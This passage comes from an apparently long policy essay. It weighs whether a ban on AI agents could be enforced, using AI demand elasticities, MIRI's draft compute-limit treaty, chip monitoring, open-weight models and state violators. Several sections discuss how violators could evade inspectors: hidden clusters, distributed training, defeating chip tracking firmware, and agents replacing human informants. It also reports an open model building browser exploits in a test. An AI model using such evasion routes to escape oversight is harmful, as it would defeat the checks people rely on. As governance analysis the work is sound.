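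When a host raised its price for a model by 1 percent, its sales of that model fell by about 1.1 percent. Without the adjustment for differences between models, the estimate was half as large. The 1.1 percent also includes requests that OpenRouter's software automatically sent to cheaper hosts, so human buyers may be less sensitive to price than this estimate.

Demirer and colleagues point out that the response across the whole market must be smaller, since many customers who leave one host switch to another, which they could not do if all hosts were banned. On this evidence, short-run demand for a broad class of AI services has an elasticity smaller than 1.1 in size. At exactly 1.1, losing 90 percent of supply would raise the price about eightfold, and at lower elasticities the price would rise more. The researchers acknowledge that demand could respond much more over several years, because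 firms take time to decide how much to use AI.

A large sale in summer 2026 gives higher figures. OpenRouter's *GPT 5.6 Discounts & Jevons Paradox* describes discounts on two new OpenAI models, which reached 60 percent for Terra and 90 percent for Luna. Daily use rose 5.6-fold for Terra and 13.8-fold for Luna, but only 11 percent for Sol, a third new model that stayed at full price. Taken at face value, these figures imply elasticities of about −1.9 for Terra and −1.1 for Luna.

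They probably overstate the effect of price. The models had been on sale for less than three weeks when the discounts began, so their use might have grown quickly anyway. When OpenRouter's 50 percent discount ended, the price of both models doubled, yet their combined use over the next six days averaged 38 percent more than during the sale. Either the discount had created new habits or something other than price was driving much of the growth. Sol is a helpful but imperfect comparison, because a more expensive model may attract different customers.

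Terra and Luna's share of all tokens on OpenRouter also rose by 7.1 percentage points, and about three-quarters of that gain came from other companies' models. Buyers switch readily when a similar product is cheaper. That is encouraging for a narrow ban that leaves similar products on sale, but it is much weaker evidence about a ban that covers them all.

#### Demand for AI as a whole

AI became much cheaper in 2026, and businesses used much more of it. Tunguz (2026), in *Will AI Deflate Like Lightbulbs or Compound Like Copper?*, reports that among customers of Ramp, a company that handles business spending, token prices fell by 43 percent while use rose 11.1-fold and spending 4.7-fold. Fortune (2026) reports that spending on language models doubled in about half a year, although the price of a token had dropped by more than 90 percent since 2023. The economist Torsten Slok called this an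 example of the Jevons paradox, in which use of a resource grows so much when it gets cheaper that total spending on it rises.

If the whole increase were a response to price, Tunguz's figures would imply an elasticity of roughly −3 to −4, depending on how one measures the price. That elasticity can't be right for a ban, because demand would have grown a great deal even at constant prices as the models became far more capable and companies learned to use them. Companies would still know how to use them if a ban raised the price.

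Shorter periods reduce this problem but give conflicting results. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, calculated that AI spending per employee at the heaviest-spending 1 percent of companies rose by about 50 percent in July 2026, soon after prices began to drop. The firm took this as tentative evidence of elastic demand. A month later, Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that spending at the same kind of company had fallen by 9.7 percent, to $7,205 per employee, while prices continued to decline. Ramp warns that August is a holiday month and that its figures for this small group are volatile. It had already raised its estimate for July from about $7,400 to $8,000.

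Kedrosky (2026) reports in *Chart of the Day* that spending on OpenRouter had stopped growing by late November and that the price elasticity of demand was approaching zero. These findings are hard to reconcile. If prices fall and spending stays the same, use must be rising about as fast as prices are falling, which means an elasticity near −1. With an elasticity near zero, spending would have fallen along with prices, unless demand was growing for other reasons.

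Token prices are also an unreliable measure of what an operator earns. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices and AI chip rents moved in opposite directions during the year. A chip can earn more while each token sells for less if it produces enough extra tokens or customers have more work for it. If inspectors search for chips, earnings per chip are a better guide to how hard they will have to work.

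#### How good the permitted substitutes are

Businesses accept cheaper models for much of their work. The average price that Ramp's customers paid fell by 41 percent between March and early September 2026, from $1.15 to $0.68 per million tokens, partly because of price cuts and partly because customers moved to less advanced models. The most advanced models' share of tokens dropped from 53 percent to 45 percent within about a month, and some companies now set a cheaper model as the default for all staff. Ramp's economist Ara Kharazian says in Roytburg (2026), *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, that businesses will pay high prices but compare the expensive models with the alternatives, and the mid-priced ones are also very good.

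Some buyers are more loyal. Anthropic charged nearly twice as much per token as OpenAI for most of 2026 without losing its business customers, though OpenAI was gaining share. Demirer and colleagues found that demand for capability varied greatly by task in late 2025. Programmers used models near the frontier, while people translating text chose much weaker and cheaper ones. Overall, at least 90% of use was on models well below the best available.

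A ban on only the most capable agents would therefore leave many current users with an adequate substitute, and demand might be elastic enough to keep the scarcity effect small. The remaining demand would come from the users who gain most from the extra capability. Because these users could also pay an illegal operator the most, an average elasticity for all users would understate how high the price might go.

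If the ban instead covered every AI system that could work for long periods without supervision, the alternatives would be human labour and simpler software. The market-wide estimates would then be more relevant, and they suggest a short-run elasticity of around −1 or smaller. But they all come from periods of falling prices. Firms that have reorganised their work around agents, and perhaps dismissed the people who used to do it, may cut back much less when prices rise than they expanded when prices fell. A government could reduce this problem by announcing the ban well in advance.

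## Would a ban on AI agents be easier or harder to enforce than a ban on drugs?

A ban on training powerful new AI models would probably be easier to enforce than a ban on drugs, because training one takes thousands of specialised chips working together. Running an existing model takes far less hardware, and anyone who has a copy can make more, so a ban on using today's agents could be as hard to enforce as the ban on cocaine, or harder.

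### The agreement MIRI proposed

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has published a plan for enforcing a halt. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would limit the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in FLOP, or single steps of arithmetic. Members would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission.

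To enforce these limits, members would move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards. Members would also ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. If a country broke the rules, members could start with sanctions and go as far as cyberattacks or air strikes on its data centres.

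The draft would not ban today's agents. Owners could keep running existing models on monitored chips. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues did not think these models were capable enough to do much to advance superintelligence. They warn that once a dangerous model exists, governments have to control its use as well as the training of new ones, which takes more invasive measures. By September 2026, the sponsors of the American bill were saying that current models could automate AI research. If they are right, governments already need those more invasive measures.

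### Finding the chips

The main argument that a ban on AI agents would be easy to enforce is that the supply of AI chips is more concentrated than any part of the cocaine trade. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits on those processors, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory they need.

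Ownership of AI compute is also concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. By comparison, about a million Americans sold cocaine each year. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 percent of the compute installed since 2022 is in the United States and about 10 percent is in China. The two governments that would lead MIRI's coalition therefore have authority over roughly four-fifths of that compute.

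Scher and colleagues estimate how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the limits, and judge how hard each would be to find:

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to reach 10²² FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Unclear |
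| 100 | 1.2 days | 4 months | Difficult |
| 16 | 1 week | 2 years | Difficult |

The clusters that could break the limit fastest are the easiest to see, because they fill large buildings and use as much electricity as a town. Drugs are harder to spot, since a courier can swallow a valuable load. But a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could train a forbidden model in less than two weeks. The limit leaves some margin for this, because companies trained the leading models of 2025 with 10 to 100 times as much computation as it allows. That much computation would take the hidden cluster between four months and three years.

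#### How many chips would escape

In a post responding to the objection that countries would cheat, MIRI's technical governance team guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring, but stresses that nobody knows. Liang (2026) reports in *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* that the 60 or so largest AI data centres hold the equivalent of about 12 million H100s, or 27 percent of the world's deployed AI compute. That implies a total of very roughly 44 million, though some of those sites are still under construction. Even to keep the unmonitored share down to 500,000, inspectors would have to account for about 99 percent of the total, which looks ambitious.

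The other 73 percent is spread over smaller sites. It would fill about 3,200 data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents each. Satellites and electricity records might reveal most sites of that size, but someone would still have to visit and monitor each one.

Smugglers had brought an estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, more than MIRI expects to escape worldwide. The comparison is a little unfair to MIRI, because China allows the import and use of those chips and nobody there is looking for them on behalf of the United States. If China joined the agreement, its own police could search the data centres. The smuggling record is better evidence of what would happen in a large country that refused to join.

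The number of hidden chips also matters less than how many of them one group can connect. A group with 10,000 chips in one building could reach 300 times the 10²⁴ limit in a year. If the same chips were split into 625 separate sets of 16, each set would need two years to reach the limit, unless the owners found a good way to train one model across all the sets. The agreement would also ban research on that kind of training.

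#### Why chips are not quite like precursors

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes controlling AI chips the way governments control uranium and the ingredients of chemical weapons. The American methamphetamine shortage of 1995 shows how well this can work when a few legal companies supply an essential input. But chips last for years, whereas drug makers use up their chemicals and have to buy more. If chip production stopped, people could keep using the chips they already had, much as Afghanistan's opium ban left traders with years of stock to sell.

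MIRI expects hidden chips to wear out but knows of no good estimate of how long that takes. Prices in China for servers with six-year-old A100s recently jumped, which suggests that old chips stay useful for a long time.

Delaying a ban makes the stock of AI chips harder to control. Epoch AI estimates that the world's AI compute tripled in 2025, so two-thirds of the compute that existed at the end of that year was less than a year old. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is still growing about 2.5-fold a year. If 1 percent of chips always escaped the ban, delaying it by a year would leave two or three times as much hidden compute.

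### Copying a model costs almost nothing

Seizing cocaine near its source adds little to the retail price because suppliers can replace it cheaply. Replacing a seized copy of an AI model would cost almost nothing. Even if police seized nine copies in ten, the owner could restore them all from a hidden disk within hours. Only the threat of punishment, the expense of hiding and the loss of hardware would deter an operator.

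Many capable models are also open-weight, which means anyone can download their weights, the numbers that define them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far these trail the best closed models, whose weights companies keep private. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot released on November 4, 2026, matched the score of a leading closed model released only 64 days earlier. By December 3 the gap had grown to 93 days, because no better open model had appeared. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

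Other measures give a somewhat longer delay. Epoch AI puts the average gap since January 2026 at four months, and its *Open-weight models* lists a gap of six to seven months for hacking skills. On any of these figures, if a government banned today's best agents, people all over the world would already have models nearly as good. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public. Their agreement would instead forbid anyone to train such models further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

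Hardware still limits who can run the largest of these models. According to the announcement on Kimi's website, K3.1 Pro is in the class of models with 3 trillion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. At half a byte each, they need 1.5 terabytes of storage, slightly more than the combined memory of 16 H100s. An operator would therefore need a cluster at or just above the size that MIRI wants to monitor.

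That protection may not last. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier. If the pattern has continued, people will be able to run something like today's leading agents on gaming computers by late 2027. Inspectors looking for data centres would miss these computers, so the police would have to rely on informants, online traces and payments from customers, as they do with drugs.

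Only a few organisations hold copies of models that companies have not released, and Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to help protect the weights of these models from theft. This security has to work every time. A customs service that misses one shipment of cocaine loses only that shipment, but a single leak would make a model as hard to control as a published one.

### Research that needs little compute

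Limits on chips would do less to stop people finding more efficient ways to train AI. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) estimated the hardware used to develop 36 technical advances in two well-known open models, based on the papers that introduced them. About half would still have been possible under a limit of eight H100 chips. A quarter needed almost no computation, though some of those needed many chips for a short test.

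The papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later testing of whether an idea still helps in a large model, so the true hardware requirements were probably higher. The hardware used for a typical advance also roughly doubled each year, and Barnett projects a median of about 1,000 H100s by 2028. A cap would then block far more of this work, unless researchers looked for ideas that they could test with little hardware. MIRI's agreement would also make testing harder, because inspectors would allow only approved methods in any monitored training run above 10²² FLOP.

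Each gain in efficiency makes enforcement harder because it shrinks the cluster a violator needs. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation required for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, two and a half years from now a single H100 could do what takes 16 today, and the monitoring limit would have to fall accordingly. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the required computation about sevenfold by itself.

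Drug producers also improve their methods, as coca growers did when they coated leaves with molasses. But however the coca is grown, the drugs still have to be smuggled across a border, whereas better ways to train AI could eventually make it possible to avoid inspectors entirely.

#### Watching the researchers

MIRI therefore wants governments to watch people as well as chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, with perhaps a few hundred essential to the most advanced work. In its post, MIRI guesses that if the best 500 stopped, progress in methods would slow to about a third of its present rate. A single chip would then be able to do the work of the 16-chip cluster in about seven and a half years instead of two and a half.

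Five hundred leading researchers are few enough for a government to know by name, offer other jobs and interview regularly, and each takes years to train. No police force could do the same with street dealers, because traffickers replace them within days.

This argument assumes that humans do the research. The MIRI post says that AIs were not yet good enough to drive progress, as far as its author knew, and that verification would become harder once they were. That caveat matters much more at the end of 2026. If agents can do much of the work, a project needs fewer experts, so keeping 500 people away from it achieves less. Anyone could also copy an open-weight model that can do useful research and use it in place of human researchers.

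### Could a drug cartel build superintelligence?

A commenter on the MIRI post asked how the agreement would prevent a Latin American drug cartel from running a successful superintelligence project. Cartels have a lot of money, are interested in unusual technology and have survived decades of attempts to defeat them. The commenter expected a ban to leave many chips with no lawful use, which cartels could acquire, and thought a surprising number of AI researchers would join them.

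MIRI replied that the problem is non-trivial and that the cartels are an interesting case. It disagreed that chips would become useless, since owners could still run today's models on monitored chips. It said governments would treat smuggling much as they treat the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It also said that few people have the necessary knowledge, and it expected social pressure and government action to keep most of them from defecting.

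Keeping monitored use legal should help enforcement, because it gives owners something to lose by selling to a cartel. Suppose a server is worth $500,000 to a legal business. If a ban made every use of it illegal, the owner might sell it to anyone for $50,000. If monitored use stays legal, a cartel has to offer at least $500,000, plus whatever the seller wants for the risk of prison. A legal market does give smugglers cover, though, as it has for the chips that reached China.

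Cartels are also less suited to training AI than their record in the drug trade suggests. That trade survives because it relies on many replaceable people and small stocks. A training project is more like a fixed workshop full of equipment, which dealers avoid. Ten thousand H100s would cost about $310 million at the 2025 price, before any risk premium, and would draw at least 7 megawatts of electricity. The chips would also earn nothing until the project succeeded, while cocaine brings in money within weeks.

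The commenter's worry is more serious if the cartel only wants to use agents that already exist. It would need a few servers and technicians to run a downloaded model for fraud or hacking. MIRI's reply doesn't address this case, because its agreement leaves such models legal.

### Governments as violators

Police can arrest a drug dealer, but a government that breaks a ban controls its own police, and other countries cannot imprison it. They usually impose economic sanctions instead, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

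A second MIRI post nevertheless cites North Korea as a good example of how the world can respond to a country outside the agreement. The sanctions made its weapons more expensive, and they may have discouraged other countries. But the same post argues that one reckless project could make everyone else's restraint pointless, and by that standard the response failed, because North Korea built the weapons anyway.

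Governments can also try to make a project fail instead of punishing it afterwards. Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to deter one another by threatening to sabotage any attempt to dominate through AI, with cyberattacks or, at the extreme, strikes on data centres. Large data centres make this threat more believable than a threat to destroy a country's cocaine trade. The threat would work less well against a government that hid several thousand chips inside a military base, and a mistaken attack could start a war.

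Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, think much less force would be needed. They argue on their website, in *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, that leaders who understood the danger would obey the ban to save their own lives. In terms of the risks and prices model, such leaders would see no profit in breaking it. Most drug smugglers, by contrast, know the dangers of their trade and still find it worthwhile.

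Yudkowsky and Soares's argument works only if leaders agree about the danger. They concede that a government might gamble if it saw a 95 percent chance of wealth and power and a 5 percent chance that everyone would die. Experts disagree about these odds by far more than that, so at least one government would probably consider the odds good enough to gamble.

The draft agreement's inspection rules are also weak. A surprise inspection of a suspected site needs the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first would consist of the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own territory, whereas a drug suspect cannot veto a search warrant. A refusal would look suspicious, though, and both countries would also run their own intelligence operations.

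### When one violation may be too many

A ban on AI agents meant to prevent a catastrophe would also have to meet a higher standard than a drug ban. The harm from drugs is roughly proportional to the quantity people use, so cutting heroin use by 90 percent prevents about 90 percent of overdoses. The AI ban can fail through a single violation, if that violation causes the catastrophe.

Suppose 100 groups would each build a catastrophic system if nobody stopped them, and enforcement reduces each group's chance of success to 1 percent. If the outcomes are independent, the probability that at least one group succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 percent. Enforcement would have to reduce each group's chance to about one in 10,000 to bring the overall risk below 1 percent. Reducing each group's chance by 99 percent therefore removes little more than a third of the overall risk, whereas a reduction of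 that size in a drug market would bring almost the whole benefit.

The most determined violator therefore matters much more than the average one. Deterring the operator with the most to gain costs far more than deterring the rest, as the earlier calculation of enforcement costs showed. Some groups may not respond to penalties at all, because they don't believe in the danger or care more about a cause than about prison. A drug ban can still work if a few such people violate it.

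The time needed to build a new and more powerful AI system, by contrast, would make a ban easier to enforce. A drug sale takes minutes, but a group building such a system has to stay hidden for months or years. If inspectors have an 8 percent chance of finding the project each month, they have a 95 percent chance of finding it within three years. At the same rate, someone who uses an existing agent for a week-long attack would face only about a 2 percent risk of being found.

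A ban that some groups evaded would still partly work if most of them fell well short of causing a catastrophe. The example assumes that any group that evades the ban succeeds, but a group with old chips and few experts might run an illegal project for years and produce something weaker than the models already on sale. How much a single violation matters depends on how close existing systems are to being dangerous, which people disagree about.

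#### Extreme harm and inelastic demand

Becker and colleagues' test is that a ban on a good with inelastic demand is worthwhile only if the harm per unit exceeds the price divided by the elasticity. This condition is hard to meet for an ordinary drug, but it may not be for a good that could cause a catastrophe.

An illegal operation earning $50 million a year, with a one in 100,000 chance of causing a $100 trillion disaster, would have an expected harm of $1 billion. Even if the elasticity of demand were only 0.1, the threshold would be ten times the revenue, or $500 million, so the harm would justify a ban, leaving aside what the government spends. A tax would not be a real alternative, because it would have to be $1 billion to match the harm, and no operation of this size could pay that.

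The result depends heavily on the probability of disaster. If it were one in 10 million, the expected harm would be $10 million, and the ban would fail the test unless demand were extremely elastic. Scher and colleagues say that bans are usually a poor way to handle dangerous technologies, but they make an exception for superintelligence because they consider even a 10 percent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who puts the risk at one in 10 million could accept all of their economics and still oppose the ban.

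Governments are also willing to do more when the stakes are large. The MIRI post predicts that frightened leaders would spend billions on monitoring and accept intrusive inspections, which it calls "verification at gunpoint". This would differ from drug enforcement, where voters in democracies tolerate only limited coercion. But the prediction assumes that governments would come to share MIRI's fears, and few of them do now.

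### Is it too late to act early?

Enforcement may work best on a market that is still below its tipping point. An illegal market for AI agents could start below that point even though the legal market is already very large, because most legal businesses close or switch to something else when a ban begins, as most American brewers did under Prohibition. The police might then be able to concentrate on the few who defy the ban.

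In the invented drug market used earlier to explain tipping points, people would buy 800 units a week if the drug were legal, and the tipping point was 100. A new ban would therefore succeed if enough people obeyed it to stop at least seven-eighths of the legal trade at once. Otherwise, sales would settle at 700. Alcohol Prohibition resembled the second case, since drinking fell sharply at first and then partly recovered.

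Large AI companies would probably obey a ban, because they have buildings, bank accounts and shareholders to lose. Their customers' response is harder to predict, because many have built their work around agents and could switch to open-weight models on rented or private servers. They would have the most reason to switch if the ban were sudden.

Acting early is still possible for systems that nobody has released, because a model that exists only inside one company has the smallest possible market. But the open-weight figures suggest that once companies sell a new level of ability to the public, anyone may be able to download something similar two to seven months later. Legislators usually need longer than that to pass a law, so an early ban would have to cover abilities that no public model yet has.

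### AI on both sides

Agents could help inspectors with much of the tedious work of enforcement, such as comparing sales records with declared chips, searching satellite images for unusual heat and checking whether the code for a training run uses only approved methods. Agents could also improve faster than most of the tools that drug police use.

Violators could use agents as well. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 studied security fixes for the Firefox browser that had been published but had not yet reached users. According to Bogaart and colleagues, it built working attacks on six versions for about $1,000 each. Chip owners could use similar methods to defeat planned tracking through the chips' built-in software, and Scher and colleagues already doubt that current chips could resist a skilled government. But a chip is a different target from a browser, and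 inspectors with the best closed models would be six to seven months ahead in hacking skills.

Agents may help violators most by replacing their accomplices. An illegal operation has to pay each human worker extra for the risk of prison, and any of them may inform on it. MIRI's agreement relies on such informants and offers them legal protection and asylum. An agent doesn't need the extra pay, and asylum would give it no reason to inform. If three people with agents could do the work of 30, the operation would save nine-tenths of those payments and have 27 fewer potential informants.

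The ban might also favour violators, because inspectors who had to obey it would have weaker tools. Governments could exempt their own inspectors, but other countries would then have to trust that the inspectors' AI agents were used only for inspections. Inspectors would still have their advantage in finding large clusters, because no software can make 10,000 chips run without electricity or stop them giving off heat.
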